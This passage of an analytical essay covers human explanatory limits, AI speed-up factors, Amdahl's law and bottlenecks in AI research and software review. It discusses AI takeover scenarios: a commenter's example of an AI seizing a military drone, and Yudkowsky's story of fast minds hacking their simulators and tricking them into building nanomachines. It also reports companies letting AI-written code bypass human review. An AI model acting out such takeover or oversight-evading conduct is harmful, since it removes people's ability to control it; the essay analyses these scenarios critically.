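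Universal minds need not be equally fast. The old and new desktop computers in the prime-number example were both universal, but the new one was ten thousand times faster. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes this point against Deutsch, arguing that he confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. But Deutsch told Patel that hardware can limit speed and memory, so the criticism applies better to Hall. A convincing demonstration that some people learn faster than others with equal interest and background knowledge would refute Hall's claim but not Deutsch's.

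Interest could also have biological causes. In an episode of The Theory of Anything, Nielson discussed whether someone who believes people are universal explainers can say that testosterone leads men to commit more crimes. If hormones can influence what people want to do, genes could presumably influence what they want to think about. Separated twins might then get similar scores because they enjoy similar things. This would be a better reply to Patel than the unidentified trait, because it doesn't require coordination between families. It would also mean that "they just aren't interested" and "it's in their genes" could both be true of the same person.

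### Cognitive closure

Differences between people can't reveal a limit that everyone shares. Darwin worried about such a limit in a letter of 1881, where he doubted whether the convictions of a mind developed from those of lower animals could be trustworthy. He thought nobody would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote the letter and trace the same doubt through Chomsky, McGinn and others. These writers argue that because the brain evolved to deal with problems in our ancestors' immediate surroundings, we have no reason to expect it to be suited to discovering the fundamental nature of the universe.

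Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people haven't solved but could, from *mysteries*, which they could never solve. McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property of the world if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks humans are closed to how brains produce consciousness, and to the nature of the self, meaning and free will. He thinks each of these has a natural, scientific explanation, which a different sort of mind might find easy.

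Closure requires that the human mind itself permanently prevent people from finding an answer. Many things that people will never know don't meet this condition. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but extraterrestrials in our position couldn't either, whatever their minds were like. A question that people never get around to answering doesn't count as closed either.

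In his most specific argument, McGinn conjectures that people always understand a thing by breaking it into simple elements and finding laws for how they combine. This works well for a clock or a chemical compound. But McGinn claims that conscious experience doesn't arise from parts of the brain in any way we could describe like this, and that our only method must therefore fail to explain it. Unlike Rees's comparison to apes, this argument meets Deutsch's demand that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why.

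### Representing a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of understanding. People understand a theory *psychologically* when it makes intuitive sense to them. They understand part of the world *representationally* when they have a coherent, true account of it. A person can have either without the other. Students of Ptolemy's astronomy could grasp it, although it was wrong about the sun and planets. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe a particle in two places at once, even if nobody can ever find the idea intuitive.

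To establish closure in his own sense, McGinn would have to show that people can't produce a true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry find that his evidence is mostly about how baffling the subject feels. He writes that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of how consciousness emerges from matter, and that "the head spins". But the ideas that the Earth moves and that creatures too small to see can kill a person once defied common sense just as much. McGinn himself accepts that humans have access to modern physics, however strange it seems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a review that McGinn had set limits to human thought without looking at the concepts scientists of the mind now use.

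This is a good reply to the argument from bafflement, but a weaker one to McGinn's conjecture about elements and laws, which Vlerick and Boudry describe in a footnote and don't examine in detail. Quantum entanglement poses a problem for that conjecture, because physicists have a precise theory of it even though the joint state of two entangled particles isn't fixed by the states each has separately. So either people can understand wholes that don't reduce to their parts in the ordinary way, or McGinn's description of our method is broad enough to cover quantum theory. If it is that broad, he needs a better reason to think it excludes consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's argument fails, but they don't claim that humans can understand everything.

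Representational understanding may also not be enough for Deutsch, since he requires an explanation and not just correct predictions. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines his kindergarten self learning enough symbol manipulation to carry out any computation. The child would have no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step he couldn't work it out again. He could follow a theory on paper without understanding it in Deutsch's sense. A physicist who finds superposition bizarre can still say what quantum theory claims about the world, find errors in a colleague's use of it and apply it to a new experiment. She has the explanation and lacks only the feeling that it is natural. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction therefore helps Deutsch only if people could understand the true theory of consciousness as well as she understands quantum theory, and not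 just follow it on paper as the child would.

### Blind spots

People's success in explaining things such as the seasons, heredity and starlight does not show that they can explain everything. This growing record is the usual reason for confidence in human understanding, but a mind with a permanent blind spot would also have a record made up only of explanations it could reach. If humans could reach only 60 percent of all possible explanations, every explanation in our libraries would come from that 60 percent, and we could not learn from the libraries that the rest existed.

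The record is more informative about questions that people can ask before they can answer them. If we could never answer half the questions we can ask, we would expect a growing number of old questions on which nobody had made progress. Many questions that once looked hopeless now have answers, which counts against a limit of that kind. But this evidence is weak, because scientists tend to choose questions they have some hope of answering. McGinn can also point to a few old questions, above all consciousness, on which there has been little progress. The record also provides no evidence about questions that no human could think of asking.

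In any case, Deutsch wouldn't use the record of past explanatory successes to make universality more probable. When Patel asked how an experiment could strengthen a theory that was already the best available, Deutsch answered that it supplies new arguments against possible rivals. Past successes can supply such arguments against rivals to universality. For example, human understanding of quantum theory and relativity refutes the claim that a mind shaped by life on the savannah can understand only medium-sized objects at everyday speeds. But past successes don't refute limits that nobody has described, and a blind spot would be a limit that people can't describe.

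An AI or an extraterrestrial could help test whether humans have a limit on what they can understand by trying to teach us an explanation that had never occurred to any human. If we learned it, our failure to think of it would have been only a gap in our knowledge. If many capable people tried for generations to learn it and failed, we would have much stronger evidence of a real limit than we could find alone.

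### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Deutsch's followers have discussed whether evidence could ever count against universality. In a June 2024 episode of The Theory of Anything, *Is the Universal Explainer Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Nielson answered a listener, Dan Gish, who wondered whether the incomprehensibility of large language models refuted the hypothesis. Their current incomprehensibility doesn't refute it. These models contain far more numbers than anyone can keep in mind at once, but Deutsch's claim sets aside limits of memory. People's failure to explain a system so far also doesn't show that they never could.

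Hall thinks the demand for a test is misplaced. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a hostile post by someone who had argued with him in the comments on a video, quotes him as saying that scientific explanations need to be falsifiable but that it is "a grave error" to demand this of philosophy. The post replies that Hall is protecting an empirical claim by calling it philosophical. Its main example is the prediction that only a person will ever explain without limit. This is a poor example because Deutsch calls any universal explainer a person, which makes the prediction true by definition. But the claim that *humans* are universal explainers could be false, because it is about what a particular species can do.

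The difficulty lies in the form of the claim. It can be written as follows:

> For every explanation that some mind could understand, there is some amount of time and memory with which a human could understand it.

Human successes and failures can neither prove nor refute the claim that humans can explain anything. There is always another explanation to try, and a human who fails may just have needed longer. "Every lost key will turn up eventually" has the same form. A key missing for fifty years doesn't refute it, because the key could still turn up.

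The claim that humans can explain anything becomes testable if it includes a time limit. Suppose an AI produces a new theory, and other AIs use it to solve new problems and correct each other's mistakes about it. Human students then study the theory for twenty years with patient teachers and good software. If none of the students can say why the theory works or apply it to an unfamiliar case, then it is false that people can learn any such theory in twenty years. This result would not refute the claim without a time limit, but its defenders would need to explain what the students were missing.

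The idea that explanatory ability is all or nothing is easier to attack. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an online essay that follows Deutsch, states that any entity able to create some knowledge can create all of it. A single entity that could explain some things but not others would refute this, but to identify one, researchers would need to prove that there are things it could never explain. They can do that for a pocket calculator, but Deutsch denies that anyone could do it for a mind that really creates explanations. If he is right, nobody could prove such a limit in humans either, even if one existed.

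### A limit in range or only slower progress

Within one lifetime, someone who learns a subject very slowly can look the same as someone who can't learn it at all. Suppose one student needs four years to learn quantum computing. A second learns ten times more slowly and needs forty years, so she might just manage it. A third learns a hundred times more slowly and would need four hundred years, so he dies without learning it, as he would if he were incapable of it. A literacy or IQ test, which takes a few hours at most, can't tell whether someone is incapable or just very slow. So even if Patel is right that hardware makes some people cognitively weaker, he has shown only that they learn more slowly. To show that there are subjects they can't learn, he would need a reason to think that the third student would still fail after four hundred years.

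McGinn's conclusion, unlike Patel's evidence, is about the range of things humans can explain. If he is right, no amount of extra time would give humans a theory of consciousness. This would give AI an advantage only if AI didn't share the limit. A machine that also had to understand things by combining simple elements under laws would share it, even if it thought ten thousand times faster than a human. To avoid the limit, the machine would need some other way of forming concepts. Its builders might be unable to design one that they couldn't use themselves, though evolution or automated training might produce one by accident.

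Deutsch could answer that a suitable device would then give people the same ability. But anyone who needed a new way of forming concepts would be like his ape, which would need a different mind to understand quantum mechanics.

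## What a speed-up gives a thinker and what it must still wait for

Even if humans and AIs can understand the same things, an AI might understand them much faster. The *speed-up factor*, k, is the number of years of human-equivalent thinking that a mind does in one calendar year. The fast mathematician who did 190 years of work on a proof in one week had a k of about 10,000.

A mind sped up by a factor of k fits k seconds of thinking into each second on the clock, so outside events seem k times slower to it.

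| k | Thinking time per calendar day | How long one second of outside events seems to last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 11.6 days |

The table assumes that the mind never rests. A mind with k = 1,000 would do a human researcher's 2,000-hour working year in two hours. Even a mind at ordinary human speed would do more than four such working years per calendar year if it never rested.

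*On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines watching a friend drop a teacup while your own mind runs at 10,000 times human speed. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, and you have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes, not several hours. If the shop's website took half a second to respond, you would wait what seemed like 83 minutes for the first page, so you could not order the replacement before the cup landed.

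*Superintelligence 5* notes that a fast mind might partly avoid this problem by being very small or by living in a virtual world. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) observes that who notices an explosion in speed depends on what speeds up. If a mind and its virtual surroundings both ran a million times faster, nothing inside would seem slow. The mind could prove theorems or debate with others there, but it would still have to wait for physical experiments to learn something new about our chemistry.

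Andrew Critch, in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, uses the same effect to explain why he thinks AI could be dangerous. Over about twelve years he found that people would ask for a single story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent it, and stop worrying. He now often begins with a slow-motion video of a train pulling into a station, where the people on the platform hardly move. He then asks his listener to imagine AI systems deciding and acting 10 million times faster than us for a year, surrounded by humans who seem as still as plants or rocks. He had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown half of them the video. Those who saw it spent longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is informal evidence that the video is persuasive, but not that a factor of 10 million is realistic.

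One commenter calculated from the frame rates that the video slows events down only about 26 times, so its two minutes cover less than five seconds of real time. At a factor of 10 million, the same scene would last about a year and a half.

### From component speed to thinking speed

Critch's figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A neuron can fire perhaps a hundred times per second, while a processor's clock ticks at least a billion times per second, a ratio of 10 million. Signals also travel about two million times faster in a computer than in a brain, according to *Superintelligence 5*. The gap in component speed has not widened much recently. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) reports that processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005 because smaller transistors still needed a certain amount of power to switch. Manufacturers responded by putting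 more processors on each chip.

A machine whose components are 10 million times faster than neurons doesn't necessarily think 10 million times faster than a human, because a thought takes many steps and a brain does a huge number of them at once. Suppose a single processor simulates a brain by updating the connections between neurons one at a time, at a billion updates per second. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each needs a hundred updates for every second of brain time, simulating one second takes 10 million billion updates, which the processor needs 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to do. It therefore thinks 10 million times slower than a human, even though its components are 10 million times faster than neurons. Ten million such processors would reach human speed if they could share the work perfectly.

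This calculation is crude, and an AI need not copy a brain connection by connection. A better program might need far fewer steps. But k depends on the program and the number of processors as well as on how fast each component switches, so comparing a transistor with a neuron is not enough to determine it.

Several commenters on Critch's post made similar objections. One called it completely implausible that a mind would run its whole system 10 million times faster, because it would have to get rid of the heat. Another thought that a factor of 100 was plausible, especially for a machine that used 100 times as much energy, and that Critch's argument mostly held at that speed. A mind could also have a small, fast program for urgent tasks and use its slower general abilities only when needed. A fly can dodge a human hand with a tiny brain. The same machine might therefore have a very high k for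 steering a drone and a modest one for planning a business.

### Measured speeds of humans and machines

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down drastically when they copy random characters, which they can't predict.

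People also take in information slowly when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. The champion at memorising binary digits managed 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Some of Zheng and Meister's figures are higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only a rough average. It is still tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that our senses collect.

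The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the positions of 14 major groups of joints ten times per second, with ten possible positions for each group.

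These figures measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, they count which key a person presses but not slight differences in force, because those don't change the text. Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and called the argument for it "pretty airtight".

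The estimate is less useful for calculating k, because it measures the results of thinking rather than the amount of thinking. Suppose a chess player considers her position for twenty minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves. Her choice carries at most 5 bits, so her rate is about 0.004 bits per second. That is about 2,400 times lower than a typist's rate, but it doesn't mean she was thinking 2,400 times more slowly.

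The speed at which a language model produces text is misleading for the same reason. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens per second, or about 75 words. That is 4,500 words per minute, against the typist's 120, which might suggest that k is about 38. But the model could have very different values of k on two tasks:

- A mathematician solves a problem in ten minutes. The model needs 60,000 words of trial and error to solve it, which takes over thirteen minutes, so its k is 0.75.
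- A lawyer drafts a 1,500-word contract in three hours. The model writes one that is just as good in twenty seconds, so its k is 540.

For a given task, k is the time a human needs divided by the time the machine needs to do the job equally well, including any time spent correcting its work. If the model's contract contained a mistake that took the lawyer an hour to find and fix, the whole job would go only about three times faster. Researchers also rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. This measure doesn't give k, since a system that completes an eight-hour task might take ten minutes or two days.

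In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks a future "powerful AI" could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His definition of the term also includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies. The speed range is an assumption, not a measurement of an existing system. He adds that the physical world, or the software the system deals with, might respond too slowly for it to make full use of its speed.

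### Amdahl's law

There is a simple formula for how much such waiting matters. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, is based on the fact that speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking when humans do it. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes on things that faster thought can't hurry. A mind with speed-up factor k then finishes the project faster by a factor of

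> 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 99 are thinking and one is waiting for a machine to run, so p = 0.99. A mind with k = 1,000 does the thinking in about 17 hours but still waits a week for the machine, so the project runs about 91 times faster. Even if k were infinite, the week of waiting would limit the speed-up to 100 times.

| Share of thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
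|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project is waiting, a mind that thinks ten times faster than a human (k = 10) already gets most of the possible benefit, and a mind a hundred thousand times faster than that gains little more. Kelly's doubts about fast minds are reasonable for such projects, but they apply much less to pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking (p is close to 1).

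The formula assumes that a fast mind would do the project the way humans do, with as much waiting, but it might need to wait less. Suppose a chemist looks for a catalyst by running 100 week-long reactions, one after another. If she spends very little time thinking between them, Amdahl's law gives almost no speed-up. But a mind with k = 1,000 could spend 19 subjective years studying the results so far during each reaction. If this let it find the catalyst after ten reactions, the search would take ten weeks instead of a hundred. A fast mind's gain therefore depends largely on how much waiting it can avoid by thinking.

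Physical action is especially hard to speed up. A commenter on Critch's post gives the example of a military drone that an AI has taken over. The AI might think 100 times faster than a human pilot, but making the drone fly 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and existing drones couldn't survive that speed.

Another commenter replied that the speed advantage would still be enormous. He compared it to a war in which one side gets only four days per year, roughly the position of humans facing a mind with k = 100. Both sides have to wait for drones to fly and factories to produce things, so these delays don't cancel out the faster side's extra time to plan. A large k can therefore help much more in a contest than Amdahl's law suggests for a project that one party carries out alone.

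### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes to ask how much being smarter helps with each task, and what limits progress when intelligence is no longer scarce. An air force with plenty of pilots gains little from hiring more of them if it has run out of planes. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
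- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors grow quickly. Even a very powerful AI could predict the paths of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than we can.
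- **Human constraints.** Legal requirements on clinical trials take time, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Chaos severely limits how far ahead even a very fast mind can forecast. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise add only about twenty days of useful forecast. Extra thinking time without better measurements would help even less.

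Amodei still thinks faster or smarter minds could achieve a lot. In his view, a small number of discoveries, perhaps one per year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and many of them could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. The same few researchers also tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Amodei estimates that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

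If he is right, thinking makes up more of biology's most important work than the long experiments suggest. The CRISPR example may overstate this, because researchers presumably needed part of those 25 years for experiments that showed how the bacterial system worked.

Amodei also expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around some of the limits. Researchers might, for example, learn to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thinks Amodei still underestimates this, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. This is a fair objection to treating today's delays as permanent. But it doesn't show how to avoid any particular delay, and a fast mind would have to find a way before it could benefit.

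### Conjectures and tests

Popper's account of knowledge gives a more general reason to expect delays. If people learn by guessing and criticising their guesses, they usually have to test a theory about the physical world eventually, and a test takes as long as the physical process involved.

Some criticism needs only thought. A fast mind could reject the Persephone myth as an explanation of the seasons without making any observations, because it could see that the myth's details are easy to change while still accounting for the seasons. It could also notice that two of its theories contradict each other. But if two good explanations fit everything anyone has observed, and disagree only about the result of an experiment that nobody has done, more thinking may not settle which is true.

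Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. It predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as a calculation from Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers needed a total solar eclipse to check this, and they made the measurements in May 1919. A physicist thinking 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would have had the equivalent of about 3,500 years to think between those dates. He might have worked out many consequences of both theories, but he would still have had to wait for the eclipse to see how much the light bent.

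### *That Alien Message*

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a very capable mind could learn much more from much less data than people expect. He argues for this in *That Alien Message* with a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one per second, in what looks like a binary code. They stop after a month and a half, having sent about four million bits. The physicists and cryptographers find that the bits form a grid, and after years of work two main theories survive. According to one, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. According to the other, it represents a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to simple rules. Ten years later the stars send a second grid, which fits only the first theory. More grids follow, one every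 ten years, and from them the physicists gradually work out the laws of the senders' universe.

The senders turn out to be rather stupid aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. To them, everything on Earth happens extremely quickly. The humans study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and then break into their computers. Next, they trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials that arrive by post, which produces the first of a series of ever more capable nanomachines. Between the first conversation and this point, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so k is about 60 billion.

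Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He grants that learning from data has a theoretical limit, since one additional bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit still allows a thinker to learn a great deal from little data. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, as in the game Twenty Questions, and each of the alien grids contains about four million bits.

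Yudkowsky is right that having little data is not in itself a reason to think a mind will learn little. But his story also supports the Popperian point. Even with ten years and a planet of brilliant scientists, the humans can't settle which of their two theories is right until the second grid arrives. The third grid then forces a major change to their physics. Thinking for so long lets them learn far more from each new grid, but they still need the grids.

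The claim about the apple has a similar weakness. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and general relativity differ in their predictions for a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for an ordinary webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of general relativity because it found the theory elegant, but the three frames wouldn't show that the theory was better than Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory, so he and a follower of Popper could agree about this.

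Yudkowsky and Deutsch would still disagree about how a mind gets its hypotheses. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. This answers Deutsch's objection that Bayesian updating can only choose among the hypotheses someone already has, because the procedure starts with all of them. But no real machine can carry it out, and thinking faster barely helps. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so a mind that searched them one by one a million times faster could only reach programs about twenty bits longer. To find general relativity, it would need a good way of guessing which programs to try.

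The humans in the story probably have this, since they are smarter than the aliens as well as faster. The story therefore doesn't show what speed alone would achieve.

The story also depends on the humans being able to replace experiments with calculation. They solve the aliens' version of the protein folding problem, simulate their designs and produce working nanomachines without any failed attempts that the aliens notice. AlphaFold is a precedent for part of this, but it learned from many protein shapes that biologists had measured in laboratories. The behavior of a machine that interacts with thousands of different molecules is also much harder to predict than the shape of one protein. The speed of the takeover in the story depends on whether a fast mind could design such a machine correctly the first time, which is an open question.

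### Bottlenecks in AI research

Even in AI research, much of which is done on computers, researchers have to wait for experiments. An experiment often involves training a model, which can occupy many chips for a long time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a data analysis titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*. If researchers became faster but had no more chips, they might spend most of their time waiting.

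Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argued in 2025 that speed would help a great deal anyway. They compare imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, 10 million years of work by one H100, a chip widely used for AI:

- An ordinary company has 10 million chips for a year.
- A slow company has 500 million chips but only about a week to use them, and fewer researchers.
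- An automated company has 200,000 chips for 50 years, and an army of AI researchers.

In the automated company, AI researchers with k = 50 would do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, but their 10 million chips would seem to them to run 50 times slower. In each subjective year, those chips would do only as much computing as 200,000 chips do in a calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the slow company to make much less progress than the ordinary one should also expect the automated company to make much more.

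The comparison is helpful because most people find it easier to imagine a researcher with only a week than one with fifty years. But the two cases aren't perfect opposites, because today's methods suit today's mix of researchers and chips, and any sudden change in that mix would cause some problems. The slow company would have these problems as well as too little time. The automated company would also be badly matched to its chips at first, but it would have decades to adapt.

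Greenblatt and Lifland also point out that the computing power available for research had grown more than 10 million times in about twelve years, so progress clearly doesn't require one particular ratio of chips to people. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, another copy of the post, replied that the bottleneck might be the number of experiments researchers can run at nearly the scale of the largest current models. That number hadn't grown in the same way, because the largest models had grown too. If results from small experiments don't reliably carry over to large models, AIs with k = 50 would still have to wait for the large experiments.

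Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. The answer depended on their model. In the basic model the two were substitutes, so more thinking could make up for fewer chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier AI systems, the two became complements, so extra thinking without extra chips would soon achieve little. Four companies are too few to show which model is right, and the data don't cover researchers who think fifty times faster than humans.

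### Bottlenecks in software

Programming provides more direct evidence about what happens when one part of a job speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked commits, which are saved changes to a program, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

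But the number of software releases rose by only about 30 percent. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. They attribute the difference to the other work people still have to do before software reaches its users.

They express this as an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If the elasticity were zero, extra AI effort would be useless without extra human effort. If it were high, AI could easily take over the human part. In economists' standard formula, with AI and humans equally important at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 in that formula, which would allow output to double. The measured bottleneck is therefore tighter than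 Amdahl's law suggests, perhaps because extra code creates extra work for the people who check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes how this happened inside one company. Its programmers submit each proposed change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the software. As AI came to write about 90 percent of these requests, their number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many requests.

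The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total number of requests had tripled, humans still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. AI-written requests were also larger and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. According to the study, the company kept up by letting more requests bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

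Other organisations show a similar pattern, though the evidence is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had contributed the requests, so it may reflect who uses AI more than the code AI writes. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30 percent. Because the rate was already low, AI seems to have strengthened an existing habit.

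None of these studies measures k, since the AI tools and the human programmers shared the work. They do show that waiting for people is different from waiting for a cell to divide or an eclipse to occur, because a company can change its rules so that some code no longer needs a human reviewer. As a commenter on Critch's post pointed out, AIs that can avoid relying on humans, and humans who leave more decisions to AIs, will have an advantage over those who don't. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to remove the delays caused by human checking, even though those delays give people time to understand what a faster system is doing.

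## How a difference in speed can become a difference in kind

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in one year, and working out how to deflect it takes a person working alone at ordinary speed thirty years of thought. A mind with k = 1,000 would have a plan in about eleven days, while the person would still need another twenty-nine years when the asteroid hit.

Both could have solved the problem, so they may have the same range. But the slower one's failure is permanent, because more thinking after the impact can't undo it. When there is a deadline, a difference in speed can therefore determine who succeeds at all.

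A difference in speed becomes a difference in kind only for problems of a certain size. If one mind thinks a thousand times faster than another and both have a year, only the faster mind can solve problems that would take the slower one between one and a thousand years. Both can solve a problem that would take the slower mind six months, and neither can solve one that would take it five thousand years. In general, with a deadline T years away, a k-fold speed-up makes this kind of difference for problems that would take the slower mind between T and kT years.

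### One fast thinker and millions of slow ones

People can sometimes meet a deadline by sharing the work. If sixty people could split the asteroid problem so that each had half a year of work, they would finish six months early.

The world has several million researchers, so on some problems humanity might already match a single mind with k = 1,000,000. Suppose there are five million of them, each working 2,000 hours a year. Together they do 10 billion hours of thinking. The fast mind, if it never rests, does about 8.8 billion. The totals are close, but what each side can do with them depends on how the work fits together:

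- **Five million separate tasks, each a year's work.** The researchers take one each and finish in a year. The fast mind does them one after another and needs about 14 months.
- **A thousand steps, each a year's work, where every step depends on the one before.** The researchers need a thousand years, because only a few of them can be useful at a time. The fast mind needs two hours.

The fast mind can do a crowd's work by switching between tasks, but the crowd can't keep up on a long chain of steps where each depends on the one before. Computer scientists suspect, but haven't proved, that some problems can't be split efficiently among many processors. Real research falls somewhere between work that can be divided and work that must be done in order. The crowd also has an advantage that these totals don't measure. Five million people have different ideas and catch each other's mistakes, while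 a lone thinker might spend a million subjective years on a bad assumption.

None of this shows a difference in range, as long as people can pass a chain of reasoning from one generation to the next. But each successor has to learn enough to take the next step. If a step required forty-five years of study and people had forty-year careers, humanity would get stuck there, however many researchers it had. So far people have mostly avoided this by finding shorter routes to old results. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that took some of the best mathematicians in Europe decades to work out. If the shortcuts ran out, the obstacle would be the length of a human life, which could in principle change, rather than a limit on what people can understand.

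### Problems that outgrow a speed-up

For some problems, even an enormous speed-up helps very little. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this growth often matters more than whether a problem can be solved at all, since almost all the problems people want to solve can be solved given enough time.

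Suppose a problem of size n takes n² steps. A mind that becomes a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times larger in the same time, because 1,000² is a million. But if the problem takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, adding 1 to n doubles the work. A million is roughly 2<sup>20</sup>, so the same speed-up adds only about 20 to the size of problem the mind can handle. The table compares a slow mind that has time for a trillion steps with one that thinks a million times faster.

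| Steps needed | Largest n for the slow mind | Largest n for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 39 | 59 |
| n! (the number of orders for n cities) | 14 | 19 |

Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, imagine the organiser of a philosophy conference who has 400 candidates, 100 places and a list of pairs who can't stand each other. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed guest list contains a forbidden pair, but finding a good list by trying every possible list is hopeless. Šekrst and Skansi put the number of possible lists at 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, but the correct number is about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup>, which greatly strengthens their point. A supercomputer checking 10<sup>18</sup> lists per second would need 2 × 10<sup>78</sup> seconds. One a million times faster would still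 need 2 × 10<sup>72</sup> seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

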